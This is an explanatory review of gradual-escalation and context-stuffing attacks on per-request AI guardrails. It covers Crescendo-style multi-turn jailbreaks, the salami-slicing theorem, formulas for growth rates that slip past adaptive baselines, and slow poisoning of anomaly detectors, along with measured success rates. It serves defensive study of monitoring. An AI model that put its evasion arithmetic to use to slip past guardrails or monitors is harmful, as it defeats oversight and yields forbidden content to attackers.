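# Gradual escalation and context-stuffing attacks on per-request AI safety detectors

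## What is a per-request detector, and what is a gradual attack on one?

A per-request detector is a safety check that judges each call to an AI language model separately, with no memory of earlier calls. Companies that run chatbots and other AI services use these detectors to stop people from getting help with, say, weapons or fraud, and to keep any one user from overloading the service. The detectors can most easily catch a single request that is plainly harmful or plainly too large. In a gradual attack, the attacker avoids such requests by making the messages more harmful or longer in small steps, so that each one resembles something the service has just accepted and the problem lies in the series as a whole.

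### Tokens, windows and resent history

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The most important limit here is the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation lists windows of either one million or 200,000 tokens, depending on the Claude model. Even the smaller window holds around 150,000 words, the length of a long novel, although the model's reply has to fit in the same space.

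A request is one call to a model, usually containing the new message and the whole conversation so far. The model retains nothing between calls (OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless"), so a chat feels continuous only because the software resends the history each time. Some services let a developer send an identifier instead of the old text, and the provider's servers then fetch the history. The model still has to process all of it again, and OpenAI bills for it again. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A session is a series of requests that belong to one conversation or to one run of an agent (a program in which a model carries out a task by calling tools such as a search engine).

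Requests therefore grow in ordinary use. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) divides a normal dialogue into a growth phase, which lasts until the context window is full, and a level phase, in which old turns drop out as new ones arrive. A service can also replace early turns with a summary, which abruptly shrinks the request before it starts growing again.

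### One request on its way through a service

Developers train the model itself to decline some requests, and a reply that declines is called a refusal. Many services also add a guardrail, a separate classifier that labels the model's inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. A guardrail commonly computes a risk score, for instance between 0 and 1, and blocks anything that reaches a set threshold. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) notes that a low threshold catches more attacks early but may interrupt people with legitimate, complicated questions. Two numbers describe this tradeoff: recall, the share of real attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags.

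In a typical deployment, a request first goes through a size check. On Anthropic's service, an input that alone exceeds the context window returns an error message saying that the prompt is too long. The check compares the token count with a limit without examining the content, and it treats a request of 100,000 tokens the same way whether the previous one had 99,000 or 900. A cap on the size of each request also does not limit the total over a session. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of how agents compress their history, distinguishes between the largest prompt in any one call and the sum over all calls. Providers do have limits on usage rate and monthly spending that apply across requests, but these measure only volume.

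The input guardrail comes next. A well-known example is Llama Guard, a family of open models from Meta. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), a paper on hidden escalation in chatbot conversations, describes such guardrails as classifiers that rely mainly on surface cues in the text and may struggle with harm that depends on context. Whoever deploys the guardrail decides how much context it receives, and some pass it only the newest message. *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks that unfold over a conversation, adapted Llama Guard 3 by giving it the entire conversation and instructions to consider where the user's requests were heading.

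A guardrail with the full transcript is still a per-request detector, though a much better informed one. It has the text of the earlier turns, but not the scores it gave them, when they arrived, or what the same person tried in other conversations. If the customer's own software resends the history, the transcript is only as complete as that software makes it. Reading a whole conversation also takes a lot of compute, so designers limit how much the detector reads. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built specifically for whole conversations, and even that one keeps at most the latest 24 turns and 256 tokens of each.

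If the request passes, the service combines it with the provider's instructions and the conversation history. The model then generates a reply token by token until it produces a stop token or reaches an output limit. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes this sequence for commercial services. The model has the most context of any stage, since the whole request is in its window, and it can still refuse, but the history also influences what it does next. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a long run of demonstrations in the conversation made models more likely to comply.

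An output guardrail then examines the reply. It can stop harmful text no matter how innocent the question was. In *TRACE*, a stock refusal replaced any reply that the classifier flagged. But an output guardrail can miss a reply that is harmful only in combination with earlier ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a user who splits a prohibited procedure into narrow technical questions, gets an acceptable answer to each, and then assembles the answers into the procedure.

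Last, the service writes a log. OpenAI, for example, saves response objects for 30 days by default, unless the customer switches storage off. A log can show the sizes, times and verdicts of a series of requests side by side, but it blocks nothing. Somebody has to build a sequence-level monitor, a check that judges the whole series by reading the log or keeping its own running record. Mishra and colleagues add that the monitor can output a running score instead of a plain yes or no. The score can trigger a warning, a request for clarification or a switch to a stricter model well before anyone ends the session.

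### The two patterns, in one session

Gradual escalation means raising the harmfulness of requests in small steps, each acceptable by itself. Mishra and colleagues define this formally. Let *g* be a risk score computed from one turn alone and τ the threshold for a single turn. A session *S* fits their definition if it violates the policy as a whole, if its highest *g* stays below τ, and if another score *G*, computed with access to earlier turns, reaches its own threshold θ. The last condition excludes harmful sessions that no score computed with access to earlier turns can detect, so test data built to fit the definition cannot be used to measure how common those sessions are.

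Context-stuffing means filling the context window with text meant mainly to take up space. An attacker can do this all at once, with one enormous message, or gradually, with steady increases.

One invented session can show both patterns. The service accepts up to 200,000 tokens per request, and its guardrail scores the newest message and blocks at 0.50. The service's hidden instructions take 4,200 tokens, the figure Anthropic's *Explore the context window* uses in a simulated session with the company's coding agent. The user's first message is 1,000 tokens long, and each later one is 2,000 tokens longer than the last. Every reply is 500 tokens long.

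| Request | New message (tokens) | Whole request (tokens) | Size check | Risk score | Guardrail verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,200 | pass | 0.03 | safe |
| 2 | 3,000 | 8,700 | pass | 0.06 | safe |
| 3 | 5,000 | 14,200 | pass | 0.11 | safe |
| 4 | 7,000 | 21,700 | pass | 0.15 | safe |
| 5 | 9,000 | 31,200 | pass | 0.21 | safe |
| 6 | 11,000 | 42,700 | pass | 0.26 | safe |
| 7 | 13,000 | 56,200 | pass | 0.32 | safe |
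| 8 | 15,000 | 71,700 | pass | 0.37 | safe |
| 9 | 17,000 | 89,200 | pass | 0.42 | safe |
| 10 | 19,000 | 108,700 | pass | 0.47 | safe |

The risk score rises from 0.03 to 0.47, but never changes by more than 0.06 between requests. The request grows to about 21 times its original size, which is still little more than half the limit. If the user had kept to 1,000-token messages, the tenth request would have been 18,700 tokens, so the other 90,000 come from the extra text. Both trends are obvious down the table's columns, but the service's two checks use only one row at a time.

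The numbers alone do not prove an attack. A programmer who pastes longer and longer error logs while fixing security software could produce a similar table, as could a novelist who works on a thriller with a growing number of draft chapters. Real attackers don't need to combine the two patterns, and their choice between them depends on their goal.

### What the attacker may want

The aim of a gradual attack is often to get forbidden content from the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines jailbreaking as inducing a model to violate its safety policies. Gradual escalation is one way to do this over many turns. The attacker is usually the user, who can only send messages and read replies.

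An attacker may also try to blind a guardrail by surrounding a harmful passage with filler or by slowly shifting the baseline, the level that a detector treats as normal. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of the filler method with synthetic eight-turn sessions that placed one harmful request among long harmless turns. They measured how well each detector ranked attacks above harmless sessions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A simple formula combining topic drift, disclosed information and declining refusals scored 0.255, worse than chance. Llama Guard 3 and another open guardrail, Qwen3Guard, each scored 1.000 when given the full transcript. This amount of filler did not defeat either guardrail, but eight turns are far shorter than a million-token context window.

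Text added early in a conversation also raises the cost of every later call, because the history goes back to the model each time. Attacks that exploit this are called denial-of-wallet, and the victim is often the user. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list them with long-context exhaustion among the threats to availability, meaning whether a service stays usable. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted redundant text in the results that outside tools returned to an agent. Token use per task rose from 179,400 with no planted text to 274,700 when they allowed up to four insertions. The agent may well still finish its task in such an attack, and the added text need not contain anything a content filter would flag.

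### Loose usage, and a missing experiment

None of this vocabulary is settled. Developers also use "context-stuffing" to mean harmlessly pasting whole documents into a prompt so that the model can use the facts in them. OpenAI's documentation describes this practice without using the term, and warns only that the answer may get cut short. Mishra and colleagues use "context stuffing" for the buried request just described, in which the number of turns is fixed and size does not increase.

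Work on gradual escalation mostly appears in research on multi-turn jailbreaks, where experimenters vary content and treat length as a nuisance variable, though it can seriously confound the results. In CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 test sessions, Mishra and colleagues found that every gradual attack had three user turns and every comparison session had one, so a program that counted turns could tell them apart perfectly. Separate studies of long-context safety examine how large amounts of text affect a model or a guardrail, generally by comparing fixed lengths.

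A third body of work studies the slow poisoning of anomaly detectors, in which an adversary gradually shifts what a detector classifies as normal. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) is related to this work. In simulated environments, its detectors went from catching almost no gradual drift to catching nearly all of it once the drift passed a certain intensity, and that threshold depended on the detector's settings. The experiment involved no chat and no deliberate poisoning, so it gives only weak support to the idea of a critical step size.

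There seems to be no published test of a deliberate ramp in token count against a content guardrail. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest experiment in *Persistent Billable State*, using a malicious tool they built for agents. In one attack, the tool's results start small and grow once the task is under way; in another, they grow only as far as an estimated limit allows. Both attacks aimed to increase the victim's bill, and the defences were caps on size, calls and spending, plus a monitor of growth from one call to the next. When the researchers replayed a recorded slow-starting attack, the full set of defences stopped it at the third turn, while the caps alone stopped it at the fifth. They did not test whether the same ramp would make a content guardrail miss a harmful request.

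## Why can many small steps pass a limit that one large step would break?

Limiting each step does not limit the total, because the total also depends on the number of steps. If each request can add at most *L*, then *n* requests can add as much as *nL*, and in a chat the user mostly decides how large *n* gets. How an attacker can exploit this depends on what the detector limits. Some detectors cap the harm that a request adds, some cap the change in size from one request to the next, and some compare each request with a baseline that they keep updating. Network security researchers have studied slow attacks on such baselines for about two decades, and most of the measurements come from their field.

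### A limit on the harm each request adds

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the argument as a theorem in *The Salami Slicing Threat*. The title refers to a type of financial fraud in which someone steals a large amount through many transfers too small to notice. They start with an ideal scorer *H*, which gives every conversation a non-negative score for harmfulness and gives an empty one zero. The harm of a new prompt is *H* after the prompt and the model's reply, minus *H* before. A single rule represents both the model's safety training and any external filter. If the prompt's harm is greater than a threshold *T*, the model refuses, and otherwise it answers as it would have without safety training. A refusal leaves *H* unchanged.

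The theorem's only premise is that there is an opening prompt and a fixed amount τ, greater than zero, such that however the conversation continues from that opening, some next prompt adds more than τ but less than *T*. (Here τ is the smallest step, whereas in the definition of gradual escalation quoted earlier it was the threshold.) If the premise holds, then for any level of harm *h*, some series of prompts ends above *h* without the model refusing any of them.

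The proof uses the premise that at each turn some prompt adds more than τ but less than *T*. The model answers each such prompt because the increase is below *T*. After *n* of them the total is more than *n*τ, which exceeds *h* once *n* is greater than *h*/τ. For example, with a threshold of 0.10, a smallest step of 0.04 and a target of 1.00, 26 prompts are enough. A single prompt that added 1.00 would be ten times the threshold.

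A stricter threshold makes the attack take longer, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Every accepted prompt adds at most *T*, so the attacker needs at least *h*/*T* prompts, which is 10 in the example and 20 if the defender halves the threshold. To rule the attack out entirely, the defender would have to set the threshold so low that no accepted prompt adds a fixed amount of harm.

This premise may not fit a real service. It is stronger than it looks, because the available steps must not shrink towards zero. If the largest acceptable increases were 0.05, 0.025 and so on, halving each time, their total would never reach 0.10. The premise also can't hold forever on a scale with a maximum, since near the top there is no room for another step, and Zhang and colleagues grade harmfulness from 1 to 10 in their experiments. It would be a mistake to make much of this, though.

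An attacker needs the steps to continue only until the forbidden answer is complete, and has no use for unlimited harm. Zhang and colleagues also present the theorem as a conceptual framework rather than a model of any specific real-world case.

The most important assumption is that the check scores only the increase. A guardrail that scored the whole transcript against the same threshold of 0.10 would stop the series by the third prompt, when the total has passed 0.12. If a guardrail scores only the newest message, small steps can still reach its limit. In the invented session above, that score had risen to 0.47 by the tenth request, and another step of the same size would have taken it over the limit of 0.50. To continue past that point, an attacker needs messages that stay mild on their own while the conversation around them gets worse. A request for slightly more detail is one example,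 since any harm depends on what the detail is about.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a real model concentrates on the newest message, using Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, and 50 harmful requests from a public test set. An attention head is a component that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token, and earlier work had linked one of this model's heads to safety behaviour. The researchers ran a ten-turn attack for each request and measured that head while the model wrote the final harmful reply. The last turn received the most attention per token in 96% of the attacks, excluding the harmless opening prompt. This fits the assumption, but the test covered only one head in an old model, and only conversations where the attack was already working. A head can also attend most to the last turn and still draw heavily on earlier ones.

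In a second experiment, they compared the model's internal activations at two layers. Activations for single harmful requests that the model refused formed their own cluster. Those for the gradual attacks drifted away from the cluster of accepted requests over successive turns but never entered the refusal cluster. This is what one would expect if refusal works like a threshold that small steps don't trigger, but two-dimensional plots of one model are weak evidence for a claim about aligned models in general.

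They add that deployed input filters such as Llama Guard behave the same way, though that depends on how much of the conversation the deployer passes to the filter. As more direct evidence, they report that screening inputs with GPT-4 lowered the attack's success on GPT-4o by only three percentage points.

The obvious remedy is to judge the prompts together. Zhang and colleagues propose a check that joins all of the user's prompts after every turn and has the model judge whether the combined text is harmful. They prove that this check triggers a refusal before the conversation reaches the threshold, provided that the harm of the joined prompts is about equal to the sum of the separate increases. In practice, the check reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 87% to 48%. The success rate of a version that adapts to the model's replies fell from 91% to 65%.

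About half of the attacks still worked against a defence that in theory stops all of them. Either the joined prompts often look less harmful than the conversation they produced, or the judge is unreliable. One possible reason is that the check covers only the prompts, while most of the harmful text is in the replies. The researchers also put 52 harmless prompts through the same procedure and saw no refusals, but with so few cases the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 6%. In long conversations, even harmless requests may get small positive scores that eventually add up to an alarm. A CUSUM avoids this by subtracting an allowance at every step.

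### A limit on the change between requests

Size is easier to measure than harm, and a detector can compare the size of each request with that of the one before. Suppose it flags any request more than 10% larger than the previous one. It would flag a jump from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, an increase of 700%, but would never flag growth of 8% per request. That growth compounds, so after *n* steps the request has 2,000 × 1.08ⁿ tokens. It reaches about 16,000 tokens after 27 steps, and after 60 it exceeds 200,000, the smaller of the two context windows that Anthropic lists.

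The limit does slow the attacker down. If a request may grow by at most a fraction *L* per step, then growing by a factor of *K* takes at least ln *K* / ln(1 + *L*) steps. Eightfold growth therefore takes at least 22 steps with a limit of 10%, 43 with 5% and 209 with 1%. A person might give up before typing 209 messages, but a program could send them all. Each further doubling adds only a fixed number of steps.

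Tight limits also interfere with ordinary use. In the harmless version of the earlier session, the user sends 1,000-token messages and gets 500-token replies. The first request has 5,200 tokens, and each later one has 1,500 more than the one before. The second request is 29% larger than the first, and growth stays above 10% through the eighth. A 10% limit would raise seven false alarms in this conversation but no alarms during the 8% ramp.

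The defender could apply the limit to the new message alone, which removes the effect of the resent history, but honest users' messages vary even more in length. Someone who asks a one-line question and then pastes in a contract increases the message size by a factor of hundreds. A limit on changes in the risk score has the same weakness as a limit on size. In the invented session, a cap of 0.10 on the change would never have triggered.

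All of these limits are vulnerable to small steps because they compare each request with the attacker's previous one. Comparing with the first request of the session would expose the 8% ramp by the tenth step, when the size has more than doubled, but it would also flag most long conversations. Designers therefore often compromise with a baseline that summarises past requests and adapts as they change.

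### A baseline that learns

A common choice is an exponentially weighted average. After each request of size *x*, the detector replaces its old baseline *b* with

(1 − α)*b* + α*x*

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, the newest request contributes a fifth of the new baseline and the influence of older requests fades step by step. The detector raises an alarm if a request is too large relative to the baseline as it stood before that request arrived, for instance more than 1.5 times as large.

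Now let the requests grow steadily by a fraction *g*. The baseline rises too, with a delay, and after a while it grows at the same rate as the requests. At that point the new baseline equals (1 + *g*)*b*, so

(1 + *g*)*b* = (1 − α)*b* + α*x*

Subtracting (1 − α)*b* from both sides leaves (*g* + α)*b* = α*x*, and therefore

*x*/*b* = 1 + *g*/α

The ratio of request size to baseline approaches a constant, however large the requests become. With α = 0.2 and *g* = 0.08, that constant is 1.4. If the baseline starts at 2,000 tokens, the ratio is 1.08 at the first step and 1.37 at the tenth. By the 27th step the request has about 16,000 tokens, but the baseline has risen to about 11,400, so an alarm set at 1.5 still has not gone off. A sudden 60% jump from a steady level would set it off, because the ratio would be 1.6.

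More generally, an alarm at ratio *R* never goes off if requests grow steadily by α(*R* − 1) or less. For α = 0.2 and *R* = 1.5, that is 10% per request, so in the long run this detector misses the same steady growth as the simple limit on change. Lowering α to 0.05 reduces the growth it misses to 2.5% per request, and growing eightfold undetected then takes at least 85 steps instead of 22. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. If the defender sets it at 2,000 tokens, no request above 3,000 gets through, however slowly the user approached that size.

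A slow or fixed baseline can keep raising false alarms after honest use changes. Suppose a customer who has been sending requests of 2,000 tokens starts a new project in which every request has 6,000. The table compares three baselines that all start at 2,000 tokens, with an alarm at 1.5 times the baseline.

| Baseline | Growth of 8% per request | Honest, lasting change to 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
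| Updated with α = 0.2 | no alarm | alarm on the first 4 requests |
| Updated with α = 0.05 | first alarm at step 7 | alarm on the first 14 requests |
| Fixed | first alarm at step 6 | alarm on every request |

These figures assume that the detector updates its baseline with every request, including the ones it flags. Designers often exclude flagged requests so that an attacker can't shift the baseline with a few extreme values. But then the honest customer's baseline stays at 2,000, and the alarms continue until somebody intervenes. The 8% ramp still goes into the average in full, because the detector never flags it.

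### Slow poisoning of network detectors

Internet backbone operators faced the same problem long before chatbots, because they have to retrain their detectors of unusual traffic as traffic patterns change. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector based on principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most. The detector treats variation along four such directions as normal and flags any measurement that lies too far from them. An attacker who controls one point in the network can add junk traffic to a route during training. If the junk varies enough, the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal and may later miss a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline.

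On clean data from Abilene, a US research network, the detector missed about 4% of simulated floods. One week of junk traffic that raised the volume on the affected links by 10% increased the miss rate to 24%. In a slower version of the attack, called "Boiling Frog", traffic grew by 5% a week, and the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a dissertation by a member of the same team, reports that the detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding whatever it had flagged. At growth rates of up to 5% a week, it rejected only about 5% of the junk. At 15% a week, it rejected considerably more at first, but after a month the junk it had accepted had distorted its model of normal traffic so much that rejections fell to the same low level. The miss rate passed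 70% within three weeks.

Nelson compares the 5% schedule with a one-week attack, which needed a roughly 18% increase to reach the same 50% miss rate. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, so the slow attack ended at a similar traffic level and mainly avoided the large single step. The comparison is rough because the one-week figure comes from real traffic and the three-week figure from a simulation. Nelson simulated traffic with stable statistics because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector often performed badly even without an attack. He argues that an attack that succeeds under conditions this favourable to the detector would probably succeed in practice. That is reasonable, but the exact percentages may not carry over.

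*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that an attacker needs far less junk traffic if the attack lasts moderately longer. A detector that retrains on recent data may offer little protection against an attacker who can wait.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues developed a defence against this kind of poisoning in *Antidote* (2009). As Nelson describes it, ANTIDOTE uses medians, which a minority of extreme values can hardly move, both to find the main directions of variation and to set its alarm threshold. On clean traffic it performed almost as well as the original detector, and at any given amount of one-week poisoning it missed about half as many floods.

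When slow poisoning increased the junk by 5% or 15% a week, ANTIDOTE's miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE rejected a growing share of the junk and kept it out of the next round of training. Growth of 1% or 2% a week continued to have some effect, but the miss rate was still below 20% after ten weeks. The original detector's miss rate was above 50% by then at the 2% rate. Nelson leaves open whether an attack designed specifically against ANTIDOTE would do better.

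Medians help when honest traffic makes up most of the data, but in a chat session every request may come from the attacker. Suppose a detector uses the median size of the previous nine requests as its baseline, and each request is 8% larger than the one before. The median is then the size of the request from five steps ago, and the newest request is 1.08⁵, or about 1.47, times as large. An alarm set at 1.5 times the baseline would still miss the increase.

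A second line of work studied attacks on systems in which computers estimate the delay between them. Each computer holds a position in an abstract space, and the distance between two positions predicts how long a message takes to travel. Computers adjust their positions according to what others report, so false reports can distort these predictions. An earlier defence discarded reports that fell outside a range calculated from previous ones or that changed unusually fast. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) tested this defence against attackers who moved their reported positions by a small amount each time.

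They ran the experiment on PlanetLab, a network of research computers, and measured the median relative error of the predicted delays. Without attackers, the error was around 0.12. When 11% of the computers reported false positions that shifted in small steps, it reached 0.25 after 500 minutes. Attackers who reported random positions caused an error of 0.23 in the same time on a system with no defence, so the filter was about as good as none against small steps. After 1,000 minutes, the error exceeded 0.5 with only 5% attackers.

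Larger steps worked faster. The error started rising after about four hours with steps of 1 or 2 milliseconds, and after two hours with steps of 5 or 10. Chan-Tin and colleagues give an explanation that applies well beyond their system. A computer has to accept some reports to be useful, and because network conditions vary, it must base the acceptable range on recent history. An adversary who contributes to that history can gradually widen the range. The researchers expected the attack to work equally well against another proposed type of filter, but did not test it.

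### What keeps a baseline in place

These experiments don't show how much effort an attacker needs in general. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculate that effort for a simple detector that represents normal data by a centre point and a fixed radius. It accepts any new point within the radius and flags the rest. Accepted points then shift the centre. In one version, the update is exactly the exponentially weighted average described above, with α = 1/*n*, where *n* is the nominal number of points in memory.

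An attacker moves the centre fastest by submitting points at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction they want it to go. Each point moves the centre by 1/*n* of the radius. With *n* = 100, moving it by five radii takes 500 points, and twice the distance takes twice as many. If the detector keeps every past point, each new one counts for less than the one before, and the same five-radius shift takes about 14,800 points. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph showed in 2006 that the number of points needed then grows exponentially with the distance. Keeping every point is a strong defence, but it makes the detector adjust more and more slowly to legitimate change.

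Kloft and Laskov also found that an outside constraint, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic, can put a strict upper bound on the attacker's gain, even when the detector has limited memory. In a simplified calculation, a share ν of the points comes from the attacker, who places each one a radius away from the current centre to pull it outwards. The honest points remain scattered around the original centre and pull it back. The two pulls balance when the centre has moved by ν/(1 − ν) radii. For an attacker with 10% of the traffic, that is about 0.11 radii, however long the attack lasts. Experiments with real web traffic and real exploits agreed closely with their bounds.

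For a language-model service, this makes it important whose requests go into the baseline. A detector that learns from one session gets all of its data from the user, so no other requests offset that user's effect on the baseline. If the detector learns from all customers instead, a single account has very little influence, but the acceptable range must cover everyone from casual users to companies that submit whole document archives. A gradual attack may fit within that range without shifting the baseline.

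The other constraint is a cap on false alarms. As a poisoned centre moves away from honest traffic, the detector starts flagging honest users, and an operator who investigates the rise in alarms can stop the attack before the centre moves far. This constraint also works only when honest traffic shares the same baseline, and a single-user session has no such traffic.

Even with a large honest majority, a bound is useful only if the shift it permits is harmless. In the coordinate experiments, honest computers kept pulling the victims back and the attackers never moved them all the way to the target position, but the errors were still large enough to make the system useless. The range of acceptable reports in those experiments also depended on recent data, whereas Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed. They warn that attackers could also poison a radius that the detector learns for itself.

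Some retrained detectors withstand gradual attacks. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examined autoencoders that monitor industrial equipment such as pumps and water tanks. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a stretch of sensor readings and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction signals an anomaly. The attacker could falsify sensor readings and knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained. The detector retrained only on readings that raised no alert, so the attacker had to proceed gradually.

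Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms to generate the poisoned readings. On synthetic data, the algorithms succeeded only for a few types and sizes of attack. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water treatment system, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Other algorithms might work, but these two failed on SWaT even though the attacker had every advantage in knowledge.

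A likely explanation is that physical readings constrain one another. If a tank's reported level falls while its inflow and outflow stay the same, the combination is suspicious even when the change is small. A request's token count has no fixed relationship to other measurements, since a user can send a longer message for any reason. A monitor that tracked length, topic and refusals together might recover some of this advantage, but these constrain one another much less than the readings from a tank do.

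## How does gradual escalation of content work on language models?

Small steps can get past a check on each request, but the attacker also needs the model to keep answering. The earlier steps help with this because the model's previous answers are part of the input for each new reply. The best-known attack that uses this is Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan introduced in 2024.

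A Crescendo conversation opens with a harmless question about the general subject. Each later message asks for a little more, and usually refers to what the model has just written instead of naming the goal. The user's messages therefore stay mild, and most of the harmful text ends up in the replies. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes an automated version in which a second language model writes each message after reading the previous reply, and changes its approach if the target refuses. The attack doesn't work on services that keep no conversation history.

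### What the earlier messages change

Russinovich and Salem tested how context affects the output of Llama-2 70B. They began with a friendly sentence, added increasingly angry ones, and measured how likely the model was to continue with a particular swear word. The probability rose significantly as the context became angrier. This is unsurprising, since a language model's basic function is to continue text in a way that fits what came before. The test shows that context changes the output, but it didn't include a request that the model might have refused.

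A second test did involve requests. It used three messages to try to get a paragraph containing a swear word, moving from the general subject to the word itself and then to the paragraph.

| Messages sent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| First, second, and a third that named the word outright | under 1% |

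The two versions of the third message asked for the same paragraph, but one referred back to the word and the other spelled it out. With the full history, the request almost always succeeded, but spelling out that one word was enough to undo this. The task was very mild, so these percentages are weak evidence of how models would respond to requests for help with weapons or fraud.

Russinovich and Salem also took a reply from a successful attack and added it to the context one sentence at a time, measuring how likely the model was to begin its answer by agreeing. When they removed the sentence with the greatest influence, the success rate remained high. The effect seems to come from the accumulated text rather than from any one sentence.

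### Explanations for the effect

Russinovich and Salem compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. On this account, the model's later answers tend to be consistent with its earlier ones. If the comparison holds closely, the model having written those earlier answers itself should matter.

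*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studies gradual escalation using five successful Crescendo attacks on two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers run on a model's internal activations, to distinguish harmful from harmless replies in single-turn exchanges. The probes were over 99% accurate on unseen examples. The researchers then applied them to the final, harmful reply of each attack and varied the text that came before it.

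The probes usually classified a much larger share of the reply's tokens as harmful when the model received only the last exchange than when it also received the one before. The share tended to keep falling as the researchers restored more of the conversation, and it rose in every case when they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content. The reply was identical throughout, so the differences came from the context.

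Next they put the entire conversation into a single user message, which removed the markers that identified the earlier answers as the model's own. The probe results hardly changed. This counts against a literal foot-in-the-door explanation, because the text had nearly the same effect whoever appeared to have written it. Hiding the content of the earlier answers made the final reply register as more harmful in some attacks. It had much less effect in others, probably because those attacks relied mainly on the user's messages.

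Five attacks on one small model are limited evidence, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to some difference between short and long conversations other than harmfulness. *GRAF* (2025) reports similar evidence from a larger set of 157 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. A multi-turn attack moved the model's internal representations of the harmful requests towards those of the harmless ones, and additional history moved them slightly further.

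Another explanation is that safety training makes the model react mainly to the latest message. The attention measurements on Llama-2-7B described earlier support this, as does the failure of the message that named the swear word. But removing the history made a large difference to the probes, which should not have happened if only the latest message mattered. The two findings are compatible if refusals depend heavily on explicit wording in the latest message, while the model uses the history to work out what that message means. That would explain why a mild request for more detail can avoid a refusal.

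Safety training may also fail to carry over from short exchanges to long ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers, which are additional training on single exchanges that disrupts the model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier work, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated multi-turn Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% against the original model.

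These tests used different attacks and judges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automated judge's verdicts sometimes didn't match their definition of success. But the gap is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it. If this account is right, training on long conversations should help, but better training on single questions may not.

None of this shows whether the messages have to escalate or whether any friendly conversation beforehand would be enough. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review with its own experiments, compared three ways of arranging the questions before a harmful request, on seven open models and with the same number of turns. The final success rate, averaged over the models, was 89% when the questions became steadily more harmful, 77% when they stayed mild throughout, and 60% when they covered the range of harmfulness in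 a shuffled order.

The results varied widely between models. On Llama-3, steady escalation succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for mild questions and 48% for the shuffled order. On Vicuna-7b, an older open model, escalation and mild questions both succeeded 96% of the time. Escalation therefore raises the success rate on some models, while a harmless lead-in is enough on others.

### Success rates, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

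In their 2025 article, Russinovich and Salem report that automated Crescendo attacks on GPT-4 succeeded in 56.2% of attempts on average across 50 harmful tasks from AdvBench, a public collection. At least one attempt succeeded for 49 of the 50 tasks. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later results vary widely.

Zhang and colleagues, who proved the salami theorem, also built an attack based on it. Another language model prepares all the messages in advance, so the attack doesn't adapt to the replies. In April 2026 they reported that a ten-turn version succeeded on 90.4% of the AdvBench tasks with GPT-4o and 91.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A version that adapts to the replies reached 95.8% and 94.6%. Crescendo reached 58.3% and 73.5% in the same test.

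An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged that any turn had produced the harmful content. GPT-4 judged every attack twice, and the lower score was kept to make the result more conservative. Among the failures examined, the most common reason was that the original request wasn't really harmful. The results don't cover Claude or OpenAI's o1 and o3 because policy restrictions prevented testing them.

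Other researchers got much lower rates on some newer models. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and counted how often an attack obtained the correct answer. GPT-5 gave the correct answer in 1.3% of cases when asked directly and in 13.0% under Crescendo. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran Crescendo on 159 harmful requests, making at most ten calls to the target model per request. The table shows Crescendo's success rates in all three tests.

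| Target model | Crescendo's success rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | Zhang and colleagues (AdvBench), 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 65% | Brown and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | *MT-JailBench*, 2026 |
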